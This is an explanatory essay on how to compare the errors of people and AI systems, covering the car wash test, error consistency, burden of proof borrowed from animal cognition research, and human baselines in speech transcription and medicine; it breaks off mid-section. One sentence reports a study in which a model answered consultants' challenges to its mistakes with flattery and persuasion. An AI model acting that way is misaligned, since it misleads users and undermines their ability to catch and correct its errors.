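# How to compare the errors of people and AI systems

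## What it means to say that people and machines make the same errors

Engineers and regulators compare the errors of artificial intelligence (AI) systems with those of people mostly to decide whether a machine can take over a task. Cognitive scientists compare them to learn whether a machine that performs like a person also works like one. These comparisons often rest on a shared-error claim, a claim that people and an AI system have the same error rate, failure mode, weakness or cause of error. In everyday talk, people often make such a claim to excuse a machine's error ("people do that too"). They also often deny the likeness ("no person would make that mistake") and usually conclude that the machine lacks an ability every person has.

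In February 2026, one question prompted both the claim that no human would make the models' mistake and the objection that humans would make it too. Someone wants to wash a car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chat assistants in the social media post that made the question famous recommended walking. Opper, a company whose software gives access to many AI models, then ran a larger trial, in which 42 of 53 models chose walking on a single attempt. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich wrote that any human instinctively knows to drive, but also recorded the most common objection to the test, that humans would fail it too. An outside firm put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent chose driving. More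 than a quarter therefore made the mistake, contrary to Wunderlich's claim. The objection doesn't do much to excuse the models either, because most of them made the mistake far more often than people did: 33 never chose driving in ten repeat runs.

GPT-5 chose driving in seven runs out of ten, and Wunderlich concluded that it was about as reliable as the average human. But GPT-5's figure comes from one model answering ten times, while the human figure comes from 10,000 people answering once each. The survey would give the same result if 71.5 percent of people would always choose driving and the rest would always choose walking, in which case no individual's answers would vary as GPT-5's did.

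### Rates, failure modes and abilities

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Chat assistants build their answers by repeating that prediction, one fragment at a time. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "bear" or "cat". Training automatically adjusts many internal numbers in both kinds of system until their outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, which is one reason people learn about these systems' failures mainly by testing them.

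The error rate is the share of attempts, or of units of exposure such as miles driven, that end in an error. A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong, and a description of one has to give both what triggers it and what the wrong output looks like. In the car wash example, the trigger is a prompt that mentions a short distance but not the need for the car, and the wrong output is advice to walk, typically with remarks about saving fuel. A weakness is a lasting susceptibility to a failure mode. It exists even when nothing triggers it, so a system with a serious weakness can have a low error rate because the trigger rarely comes up.

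Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence is what it can do under good conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, took this distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology, where it keeps researchers from concluding too much from a slip. For example, a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows that the past tense of "swim" is "swam".

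A mistake does not by itself show that a language model lacks an ability, though people who dismiss the models tend to assume it does. *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reconstructs one critic's argument roughly as follows: the models make ridiculous mistakes that no human would make, therefore they cannot model the world. In at least one case, the evidence points the other way. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions modelled on the car wash question, each with an impossible plan hidden among distracting numbers, and kept the versions that a strong model got wrong. The best of 12 language models avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of cases. But when the researchers removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, the models could often supply it.

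Right answers call for the same caution, because a model can reach them for the wrong reason. It may recommend driving to a car wash because the car must be there, or because it favours driving whatever the errand. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues paired each scenario with a near-copy in which the hidden requirement no longer applied, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Across 100 pairs, ten models still chose the more demanding option in 12 to 39 percent of trials where it was unnecessary. Human raters did so about 10 percent of the time, but that figure is biased in their favour because the same raters' judgements had decided which scenarios went into the test.

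### Five claims

The claim that people and machines make the same errors can mean at least five things. The table lists them from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate | People and the system err on the same share of attempts | A difference between the rates larger than a margin fixed in advance |
| Same conditions | Whatever makes errors more likely in people makes them more likely in the system | A change that raises one error rate and leaves the other level, or lowers it |
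| Same items | People and the system fail on the same individual questions, pictures or cases | Shared failures no more numerous than the two error rates would produce by chance |
| Same wrong answers | Where both fail on an item, both give the same wrong output | Wrong outputs that match no more often than chance would have them match |
| Same cause | One kind of process or limitation produces the errors in both | Removal of the supposed cause ends the errors in one and not in the other |

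The excuse "people do that too" doesn't establish any of the claims in the table, because it is true as soon as one person has made the error once. Who should provide the further evidence is a separate question.

A person and an image classifier can have the same error rate whether or not they make the same errors. Suppose each names the animals in 100 photographs and gets 90 right, an error rate of 10 percent. If both fail on the same ten photographs and give the same wrong names, their answers never differ, so somebody who uses the classifier to check the person's work will find none of the errors. If they never fail on the same photograph, both are right on 80 and exactly one is right on the other 20. All ten of the person's errors then show up as disagreements, but so do the classifier's ten, and a third party has to look at 20 photographs to settle who was right.

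If two observers each get a tenth of the items wrong and their errors are unrelated, they will still both fail on about one item in a hundred. Researchers therefore prefer a measure called error consistency, which corrects the raw overlap for chance. Overlap also doesn't show whether the observers gave the same wrong answers. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, imagine two systems of almost equal accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other bears for books. If both fail on the same ten bears, their errors overlap completely even though they never give the same wrong answer.

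People and AI systems can make errors at similar rates but under different conditions. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports a test that asked people and language models to apply grammatical rules to invented words in four languages. Overall accuracy was comparable, but English was hardest for the people and Catalan for the models.

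People and models can also show an effect in the same direction while their error rates are far apart. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 language models written versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. One task presents a sequence of letters and asks whether the current letter matches the one two places back. Both people and models wrongly reported a match more often for lures, letters placed so as to resemble a match, than for ordinary letters. But on the ordinary letters, models wrongly reported a match 33 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for people. The kinds of agreement in the table are therefore not strictly ordered, since only a complete match of failed items guarantees an equal error rate.

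The errors of image classifiers partly overlap with those of people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on photographs distorted by blur, noise and similar effects. It found that when the distortion was moderate, people were more similar to one another in which pictures they got wrong than the models were to people.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compares the wrong answers of language models and students on 3,202 multiple-choice school questions. When small models answered wrongly, they picked the students' most popular wrong option about half the time. Larger models did so up to 59 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so the models matched the students more often than the one third expected from random choice, but they still often chose a different wrong answer.

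Finding that people and machines make the same errors also does not establish their cause. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues observe that two students who keep choosing the same wrong option in an exam may share a misunderstanding, or the question may be ambiguous, in which case the resemblance comes from the test. Different errors do not rule out a common cause either. Firestone points out that a classifier has to choose from a fixed list while a person can usually name an object freely, and that human vision is blurred at the edges while a digital image may be sharp throughout. Such differences could lead two systems with similar abilities to give different answers, so the last row of the table requires an intervention and not merely a difference in behaviour.

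### Why equal rates can need different checks

Institutions have built their safeguards around the ways people fail. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives several examples. Casinos rotate their dealers because attention fades, and hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterward. Each safeguard targets a particular kind of error, and how well it works on an AI system depends on whether the system's errors occur in the same places as people's.

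Suppose an office handles forms for eight hours a day, and its clerks make 100 errors a month, 80 of them in the last hour, when they are tired. The office rechecks every form from that hour, which catches those 80 errors. It then replaces the clerks with a program that also makes 100 errors a month, but spread evenly over the day. Rechecking the last hour now catches only about 12 errors, and the number of uncaught errors rises from 20 to about 88, even though the error rate is the same.

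People also rely on expressed doubt to catch errors. Schneier and Sanders note that a person who gets calculus wrong is also likely to admit not knowing calculus, whereas a language model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. The data of Hou and colleagues support a milder version of this claim. On two-choice questions, their models were less accurate than people (66 versus 72 percent) and more confident. When a randomly chosen right answer was compared with a randomly chosen wrong one, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 71 percent of the time for people and 57 percent for models; chance would be 50 percent. The probabilities that the models computed internally for each option separated right from wrong answers about as well as people's stated confidence did. A reviewer could therefore use those probabilities to flag errors that would be missed by relying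 on the models' expressed doubt. All the models had publicly downloadable weights, and the gap was small and uncertain among the nine largest, so the finding may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

Challenging a model's answer may not get an error corrected. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants who pressed a model on its mistakes got flattery and other persuasion instead.

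Schneier and Sanders also hold that machine errors occur at seemingly random times and don't cluster by topic. Later evidence suggests that they do cluster, but in categories a human supervisor might not think to check. Li and colleagues tested 14 language models on everyday problems with a hidden requirement. The models were right 61.5 percent of the time when some object had to be at the destination, and between 82 and 93 percent of the time for other kinds of requirement. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers, which together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, so adding another reviewer of the same kind might have helped little with that type of error.

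Machines permit some checks that people would not tolerate, such as asking the same question many times, which Schneier and Sanders recommend. Repetition exposes errors only when the answers vary. It would have exposed GPT-5's unreliability on the car wash question, but not the errors of the 33 models that were wrong every time.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

An analogy can suggest that the errors of people and machines have a common cause, but it cannot test whether they do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models which invent facts are guessing "like students facing hard exam questions", but only observations of both students and models could show how far the likeness goes. Head-to-head tests, in which people and machines attempt the same task, can show whether they make errors at the same rate, but only for that task and that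 group of people. Experiments that vary one condition at a time, while holding instructions, time and answer options equal, can show whether people and machines make errors under the same conditions. To show that they get the same items wrong or give the same wrong answers, researchers need a record of every response, not just a published average.

It is hardest to show that the errors of people and machines have the same cause. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that 46 language models and two groups of people made errors on similar everyday problems, but they acknowledge that this behaviour fits more than one explanation. They therefore altered the activity of units inside the models to see which units produced the human-like answers. Nobody could do the same to the human participants, so the cause of their errors can only be inferred.

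Records from ordinary use support fewer conclusions. Researchers can use accident records to compare the accident rates of driverless cars and human drivers if the records include the miles driven, and to compare the conditions in which accidents happen if they also note the road and the weather. Incident reports can establish that a failure mode exists, but they can't establish its rate without a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong.

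## Who has to justify a claim of shared weakness

People usually support a claim of shared error with an analogy before they have any other evidence. For example, when a language model cites a book that doesn't exist, they conclude that it must be bluffing, because students who are short of sources sometimes bluff in the same way. This argument infers a similar cause from similar behaviour. Philosophers have long studied such arguments as part of the problem of other minds. People know from their own case that thirst makes them drink, so when they see somebody else drinking, they conclude that the other person is thirsty.

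### What an analogy can establish

The standard objection is that the sample is too small, because however often a person notices their own thirst, all of those observations come from one mind. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, points out that some inferences from a single case seem sensible and others silly. A man can infer from his own navel that other people have navels, but not from his purple bow tie that they own purple bow ties. Whether the inference is sensible depends on what else he knows, for instance about how people are born and how they buy clothes. Sober concludes that without such background assumptions, the cause of one creature's behaviour is no reason at all to assign the same cause to another's.

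For related animals, evolution can supply the missing assumption. Suppose that people and chimpanzees both show a behaviour that their remote ancestors lacked. If the same mental process produces it in both, that process may have evolved once, in a common ancestor. If different processes produce it, at least two evolutionary changes must have happened. Biologists often prefer the family history that needs fewer changes, which here favours a shared process. The primatologist Frans de Waal uses this argument to defend attributing human-like mental states to apes. Sober accepts it only where both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. Some insects make "slaves" of others, but that behaviour does not share an origin with human slavery, so the argument gives no reason to look for human motives in the insects. He adds that if the behaviour depends on different physical states in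 the two species, both explanations may need the same number of changes. The argument then no longer favours a shared process, but this does not show that the processes differ.

People and language models did not inherit their errors from a common ancestor, so an argument from common ancestry can't show that the errors have the same cause. Models learn from text that people wrote, which makes similar errors likely but also weakens the inference to a similar cause. A model may state that lightning never strikes twice in the same place because many people have written it, and whatever first led people to believe it may not be what leads the model to state it.

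An analogy can still help researchers decide what to test. De Waal recommends that they use their own experience as humans to form hypotheses about animals and then check them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* calls this heuristic anthropomorphism. Comparing models with students can also suggest a test. If models invent references because a blank answer scores zero, as in many exams, they should invent fewer when a wrong answer scores lower than a blank.

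### Whoever asserts must show

People who disagree about a claim of shared error often also disagree about who should supply the evidence. They can appeal to three rules: whoever makes a claim must support it; a default hypothesis stands until someone refutes it; and the more harm a claim would cause if it were wrong, the stronger the evidence for it must be.

Both sides have to support their claims. Someone who excuses a model's error with "people do that too" should say which people, how often and under what conditions. Someone who replies that no person would make that mistake is also making a claim about people. A single counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and the car wash survey found many.

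While neither side has shown anything, the consistent position is to suspend judgement, but it is easy to slide from there into denial. Andrews and Huss describe this slide among sceptics about animal minds in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*. Psychology students learn that a false positive (a Type I error) is worse than a false negative (a Type II error), and sceptics conclude that it is safer to deny an animal a human trait than to grant it one. But on the usual definition, a Type II error is only a failure to reject a false hypothesis, which involves no false statement. A researcher who declares that chimpanzees lack an ability they have does make a false statement, which Andrews and Huss call a Type IIA error. Their example of the slide is a paper co-authored by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, which says that nonhuman animals "didn't (and still don't) get it", where "it"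 is a human way of reinterpreting the world.

Similarly, someone who has no evidence can say that nobody has shown that this model errs for human reasons, but cannot justifiably claim that its errors have nothing to do with human ones.

Suspending judgement is often impractical, however. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays has to decide which checks to keep, even if no one has shown how the software's errors compare with those of radiologists. Defaults are appealing partly because they provide a provisional answer in such cases.

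### Defaults that stand until refuted

The best-known default in the study of animals comes from Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British pioneer of comparative psychology. In his canon of 1894, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes in full, Morgan told researchers not to explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one would do. Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, though an observer might have thought it understood latches.

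Sober objects that researchers who follow Morgan's canon will less often credit an animal with a faculty it lacks, but will more often deny it a faculty it has. A rule with the opposite bias would do the reverse, so reducing one kind of error can't justify either rule. The canon also can't rest on a general preference for simple explanations, although most people now read it that way. Morgan wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", and he thought the simplest hypothesis about animals was that they are just like us.

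Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for His Canon*, find a better argument in Morgan's work. Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces the behaviour, the behaviour is no reason to think the higher one evolved. Clatterbuck and Sober set out this argument without endorsing it. Its assumptions concern natural selection and don't obviously hold for a system that acquires its abilities by training on text.

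Defenders of a default also call their preferred hypothesis the null hypothesis, a term borrowed from statistics. In *Not Null Enough*, Bausman and Halina (2018) explain why only the statistical version deserves its privileged status. In a memory experiment, the null hypothesis is that the treatment had no effect and that any gap between the groups came from other influences, such as age and education. Researchers know that these influences exist, spread them randomly across the groups, and estimate their size from the variation within each group. It therefore makes sense to ask whether these influences could explain the result before crediting the treatment.

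Bausman and Halina contrast this with a dispute about chimpanzees, which prefer to steal food that a competitor can't see. The dominant explanation is that chimpanzees keep track of what the competitor sees. Povinelli and colleagues propose instead that chimpanzees follow rules about behaviour, such as one linking an open line of gaze to a fight over the food, and they call this the null hypothesis. Bausman and Halina call it a "pseudo-null" because it is a rival account of the cause, and nobody has measured it in advance as experimenters measure noise. Its proponents have generally not looked for evidence that chimpanzees have the particular rules they would need, and they treat a failure to refute the hypothesis as support for it, even though the test may have been too weak to refute it.

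De Waal starts from the opposite default, that apes and people are cognitively similar, and calls the failure to recognise human-like traits in animals "anthropodenial". Andrews and Huss call this error "anthropectomy", and they find no general reason to prefer either default. Textbooks advise choosing the dull outcome as the null hypothesis, but people disagree about which outcome is dull. Some would be amazed if apes could read minds, and others if our close relatives had none of our special abilities.

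A comparison of people and AI systems can start from "no difference" or "no similarity", and each is a substantive claim about the world. Suppose people get 10 percent of a large set of questions wrong and a model gets 20 percent wrong. A researcher who collects 50 independent answers from each and applies an ordinary significance test will miss the difference about seven times in ten. When that happens, a researcher whose default is "no difference" reports that the model errs no more often than people. A colleague whose default is "no similarity" looks in the same answers for proof that the rates are within some small margin of each other, finds none, and continues to treat them as different, although 100 answers are too few to support either conclusion.

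Mikhalevich (2014), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, argues that the bias against animal minds comes partly from using parsimony to choose the null hypothesis. She would keep a default but have researchers choose it using relevant empirical and theoretical information. On this approach, "no similarity" would be a poor default for a misconception that is common in a model's training text, and a better one for errors that depend on tiredness. Dacey (2018), in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, contrasts such case-by-case defaults with evidentialism, which uses no default and compares the hypotheses on the evidence for each. Evidentialism suits shared-error claims better, because researchers who have enough background evidence to choose a default well can count that evidence directly, without a default.

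*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* defends bias on different grounds, arguing that a research community gains when members with opposite biases compete. That may be a good way to organise research, but it is little help to a hospital or regulator that has to act on the result.

### When a mistaken claim would do harm

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the standard method of testing one hypothesis against another, did not think mathematics could settle which error to guard against. Bausman and Halina quote their comparison with a court, where the consequences determine whether convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The same reasoning supports the rule that the burden of proof should grow with the harm.

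The rule can be made exact. Suppose somebody claims that the hospital's software misses the same fractures as its radiologists do, so that the existing checks will catch its errors. If the hospital accepts this claim and it is false, patients go home with untreated fractures. If the hospital rejects the claim and it is true, it pays for a check it didn't need. The hospital should accept the claim only if its probability exceeds

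cost of false acceptance ÷ (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection).

If falsely accepting the claim is nine times as bad as falsely rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent.

People will disagree about the harms involved, and even those who agree on the principle may require different amounts of evidence. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed protecting a whole order of animals once researchers find one credible indicator of sentience in one of its species. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that one critic thought this required too little evidence and wanted many more independent indicators. Another thought it required too much when several weak lines of evidence support the same conclusion.

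Wrongly denying a shared weakness can also cause harm. A clinic that withdraws a useful tool because its errors look inhuman may leave patients with something worse, so the heavier burden of proof can fall on whoever denies the similarity. How strong the evidence must be also depends on the decision. A hospital may need to be 90 percent sure of a claim before acting on it, but that requirement doesn't make the claim less probable. A researcher who reports only "not shown" because the hospital's threshold wasn't met will mislead readers who want to use the result where a mistake would do less harm. It is better to publish the strength of the evidence and let each user apply their own threshold.

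### Human standards for machines

Even people who accept these rules can apply them unevenly. Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, describes a bias he calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other animals by an exaggerated picture of what people typically do. A critic who faults a language model for losing track of a long argument shows the same bias if most people would lose track of it too. The critic can correct for this by testing people on the same argument.

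In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) identify two errors people make when they judge language models by human standards. One, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is treating every failed test as proof of a missing ability. The failure may instead come from an auxiliary demand, such as an unfamiliar answer format, or from a limit on computation. For example, one experimental model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was "too big" for the old ones. It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps, but switched to the right answer, "glow sticks", after more steps. A network that has learned a general method for a kind of addition can also give wrong answers because examples it memorised earlier interfere with that method.

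Anyone can use such explanations to excuse any failure, so whoever offers one must also justify it. Millière and Rathkopf make the excuse testable by requiring that the cause of the failure lie in parts of the system that don't contribute to its success. Researchers can look for that cause by examining the model's internal workings.

"Mechanistic chauvinism" is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. Suppose a model adds numbers by a general method that no person uses. Millière and Rathkopf argue that it is competent at addition as long as the method works on new numbers. A table of memorised sums would not count as competence, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

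One objection is that human cognition is the only proper standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learn from human text. One answer is that researchers may use human abilities as a guide to what to look for, but shouldn't treat them as conditions every thinking system must meet, or include the physical basis of an ability in its definition. If "understanding" meant something only neurons could do, no experiment on a computer could help show whether the computer understands.

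This is a good answer when the question is whether a machine can do something. It has less force against someone testing a claim that people and machines share an error, because that claim is about people and they have to be the standard. Even then, a difference in internal process doesn't prove that a machine's error is a sign of incompetence.

### Reading people as language models

Changing how we describe people can also make people and machines look alike. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) coins the title word for the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model. For a long time only people produced fluent, responsive language, so listeners took it as a sign of a mind. Now that language models produce it too, Capraro argues, people may draw the reverse inference, that if models can speak like humans, perhaps humans think like models. Technical vocabulary makes this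 inference easier. Once "hallucination" and "training data" are everyday words, it seems natural to say that a witness with a false memory hallucinated because of her training data. This only describes the witness in terms borrowed from the machine, though it can sound like evidence that the two share a failure mode.

Capraro accepts that people, like language models, predict, imitate, generalise from experience and recombine what they have learned. He thinks the comparison becomes biased when someone treats these partial likenesses as a general account of the mind and ignores bodies, emotions, childhood development and answerability to others. He presents the social effects of LLMorphism as hypotheses because there is no direct evidence yet of how common it is or what effects it has.

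A list of differences between people and language models can't settle whether they share a particular error. People have bodies and language models don't, but that matters only if having a body affects the error in question. It may well affect mistakes about whether a sofa will fit through a door. It is harder to see why it would affect mistakes about which of two similar names belongs to which author. Whoever cites a difference has to show that it is relevant, as does whoever cites a likeness.

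### How far a shared pattern should move a belief

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of that evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under a rival hypothesis. Suppose people and a model both make more errors when a question contains an irrelevant number. If the probability of this pattern is 0.8 when the errors have a shared cause and 0.4 when they have separate causes, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2.

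The updated odds are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If the odds of a shared cause were 1 to 4 (a probability of 20 percent), they become 2 to 4 (about 33 percent). Counting cases gives the same result. Among 100 such comparisons, 20 would have a shared cause, and 16 of those would show the pattern. The other 80 would have separate causes, and 32 of those would show it. So a third of the 48 comparisons that show the pattern have a shared cause. The evidence supports the claim of a shared cause, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

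The ratio depends equally on the 0.8 and the 0.4, but people who argue by analogy tend to focus on the 0.8, which measures how well the pattern fits their explanation, and neglect the 0.4. If almost any system would do worse on questions with irrelevant numbers, the probability under separate causes may also be 0.8, and the pattern is then no evidence. If separate causes would produce the pattern only 4 percent of the time, the ratio is 20 and the odds rise from 1:4 to 5:1. Unusual errors are therefore better evidence than common ones, provided the model could not have copied them from human text. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* similarly recommends that animal researchers test for errors, biases and limits instead of successful problem solving.

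Further patterns multiply the odds only if each adds independent evidence. Two studies that reuse the same ambiguous questions should not count as two findings.

The other rules for the burden of proof can also be expressed as odds. Someone who insists on a default is effectively choosing very lopsided starting odds, often without giving a reason. The harm rule sets the odds needed before acting. Odds of 1 to 2 may justify a further experiment, but the hospital with a 90 percent threshold needs 9 to 1. A reader who began at even odds would now be at 2 to 1, and would still disagree with the reader who began at 1 to 4. But both can agree that the new evidence doubled the odds, so researchers should report that figure separately from their conclusion.

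### When "people do it too" is true

If a bank's loan officers and its software both wrongly refuse 1 percent of good applicants for the same reason, the software's errors could still be more or less acceptable than the loan officers' errors.

If 1,000 bank officers each handle 1,000 good applications a year and wrongly refuse 1% of them, they refuse 10,000 people. Software with the same error rate wrongly refuses the same number when it handles those million applications. Scale matters when the software is so cheap that the bank screens people it would not have screened otherwise, or so fast that thousands of refusals go out before anybody notices a fault.

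The two groups of refused applicants would also fare differently in a second review. If the officers' errors are unrelated, a second officer would accept about 9,900 of the 10,000. A second copy of the same program would refuse all of them if it answered the same applications in the same way. Real officers share training and prejudices, so the difference is usually smaller. Researchers have to measure how much the errors of different AI models overlap.

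Officers and software also differ in accountability. An officer can give reasons, apologise and face discipline, and the bank can ask whether she was careless. Capraro warns that people who describe human action as pattern completion may stop asking such questions. The software can't be held accountable for its refusals, so the bank or the supplier has to answer for them, and an applicant may not know which of them is responsible. But the supplier can correct every copy of a program at once, while the bank would have to retrain 1,000 officers one by one.

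People also tolerate some human errors only because they have had no better option. Once a better option exists, those errors are a reason to stop relying on people for that task rather than to accept the same errors from a machine. But an error that no person would make can be harmless. If a program occasionally enters a date in a thirteenth month, a one-line check will reject every such date.

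## Head-to-head tests and the human baseline

Anyone who says that a machine errs less often than people needs an error rate for people. Researchers usually get one from a head-to-head test. The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people in such a test, which researchers compare with the machine's. It depends heavily on who those people are and how they work, so two careful teams can get different baselines from the same material.

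### Two human error rates for the same recordings

The best-known case is the transcription of telephone conversations. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft researchers reported that their software transcribed recorded calls about as accurately as professional transcribers. They used two sets of recordings, Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a given topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) gives error rates of 5.8 percent for the software and 5.9 percent for people on Switchboard, and 11.0 percent for the software and 11.3 percent for people on CallHome.

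A team at IBM then measured human error rates on the same recordings and got 5.1 and 6.8 percent. The table shows how the two procedures differed.

| | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| What the transcription company knew | Handled the recordings like its ordinary weekly work | Knew about the experiment and took an active part |
| Transcribers | Had no special instructions | Had good past results and learned the conventions of the reference transcripts |
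| Listening | One person transcribed and a second corrected | Three people transcribed in parallel and a fourth checked their work, with 12 to 18 passes in all |
| Context | Separate snippets of roughly one utterance each | The entire conversation |
| Final transcript | The corrected one | The one from whichever transcriber made the fewest errors on the test |
| Human error rate, Switchboard | 5.9% | 5.1% |
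| Human error rate, CallHome | 11.3% | 6.8% |

Microsoft's software was as good as people by Microsoft's baseline, but by IBM's baseline it made 14 percent more errors than people on Switchboard and 62 percent more on CallHome.

Both baselines are valid. A company that wants to know whether software can replace its transcription supplier should compare the software with that supplier's normal work, which is what Microsoft measured. IBM's figure is more useful for judging how accurately people can transcribe speech when they try hard. Stolcke and Droppo note that IBM could have hired more transcribers or let them confer, so even its figure is not the limit of human accuracy.

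Both teams also gave the human transcribers an advantage. IBM used the test's own answers to pick the best transcriber, so that person's lead may have been partly luck. Microsoft adjusted the format of the human transcripts by trial and error to match the reference, which Stolcke and Droppo admit was in effect "cheating" for the transcribers' benefit.

People also write the reference transcript, and some speech is ambiguous. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites earlier research in which 95 percent of the disagreements between very careful transcribers were judgement calls, for example over rapid speech or contractions. In similar recordings, careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5 percent of words, so much of IBM's 5.1 percent may be disagreement of this kind.

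### Which words people and the software got wrong

Stolcke and Droppo also compared the errors that the transcribers and the software made in Microsoft's test. The two tended to make more errors on the same speakers. The correlation between their error rates across speakers was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The words that both people and software most often missed or added were short ones such as "I", "and" and "it".

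The one clear exception was that the software wrote an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" in place of a hesitation such as "uh" 74 times, while people did so only nine times. A speaker who says "uh" usually wants to go on talking, while a listener who says "uh-huh" is inviting the other person to continue. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that people notice this difference because they follow the conversation, which the software did not model. *Achieving Human Parity* offers another explanation, that the software learned from transcripts that annotators had made quickly. Neither explanation is supported by an experiment. The confusion added only about 0.2 percentage points to the software's error rate.

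People also left out more words than the software did. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* suggests that they may have skipped words they were unsure of, or that professional transcribers are under pressure to work fast. If haste is the reason, the difference is due to the job rather than to human hearing.

At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of transcripts and asked which one a person had written. Most had some background in speech processing. The visitors chose correctly in 188 of 353 trials, or 53 percent, which is not reliably better than guessing. The comparison of individual words is also uncertain because the test recordings were short. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors*, which used 1.3 million words, warns that such small samples can give unreliable counts.

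The software made more errors on four of the 40 Switchboard speakers, probably because they were harder to understand. The other 36 also appeared in the recordings that the software had learned from, and the IBM team suspected that this had lowered its error rate. But human transcribers, who had no such advantage, showed almost the same gap. Their error rate was 7.7 percent on the four new speakers and 6.0 percent on the rest, compared with 7.5 and 5.9 percent for the software.

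### Choosing the people

Which people an AI system should be compared with depends on the claim being made. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, observes that tests use the performance of actual people, while debates about replacing doctors often assume an ideal doctor. He looked at the data from a much-cited comparison of ChatGPT with doctors answering medical questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, and 22 percent of the doctors'. The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211, and one doctor's whole reply to a worried questioner was "The answer simply is no.." The comparison is fair if the alternative to a chatbot is a forum, but it is much weaker evidence of what the same doctors would tell a patient in their clinic.

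The expertise of the people tested matters just as much. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 study of prenatal diagnosis, compared three language models with two physicians. The less senior physician answered 80 percent of the questions correctly, fewer than any of the models, but the chief physician did better than the models on clinical reasoning. If the study had included only one physician, whether doctors or models came out ahead could have depended on which physician it was.

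*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* gives separate results for three senior and three junior physicians. When looking for basic errors in reports, the seniors were right 75 percent of the time, the juniors 58 percent, and the models 42 to 43 percent. For a hospital where junior staff check the reports, the juniors' figure is a better baseline than the overall human average of 67 percent. On a different task, recommending follow-up, the models scored higher than the physicians.

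Small groups give unstable baselines. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, four gastroenterologists scored between 38 and 69 percent. Their mean was 51 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of population averages reasonably compatible with the data) from 27 to 74 percent. The best model beat all four with 84 percent, but four doctors are too few to show more than roughly how gastroenterologists in general would do. More questions would not have helped much, because they would only have measured the same four doctors more precisely.

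### Conditions and scoring

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, give three principles for head-to-head tests: they should account for how people and algorithms differ, give both matching trials, and follow the normal practices of psychological research. In their example, participants saw pictures of invented objects, five of each of five kinds and one of a sixth, and then classified new pictures.

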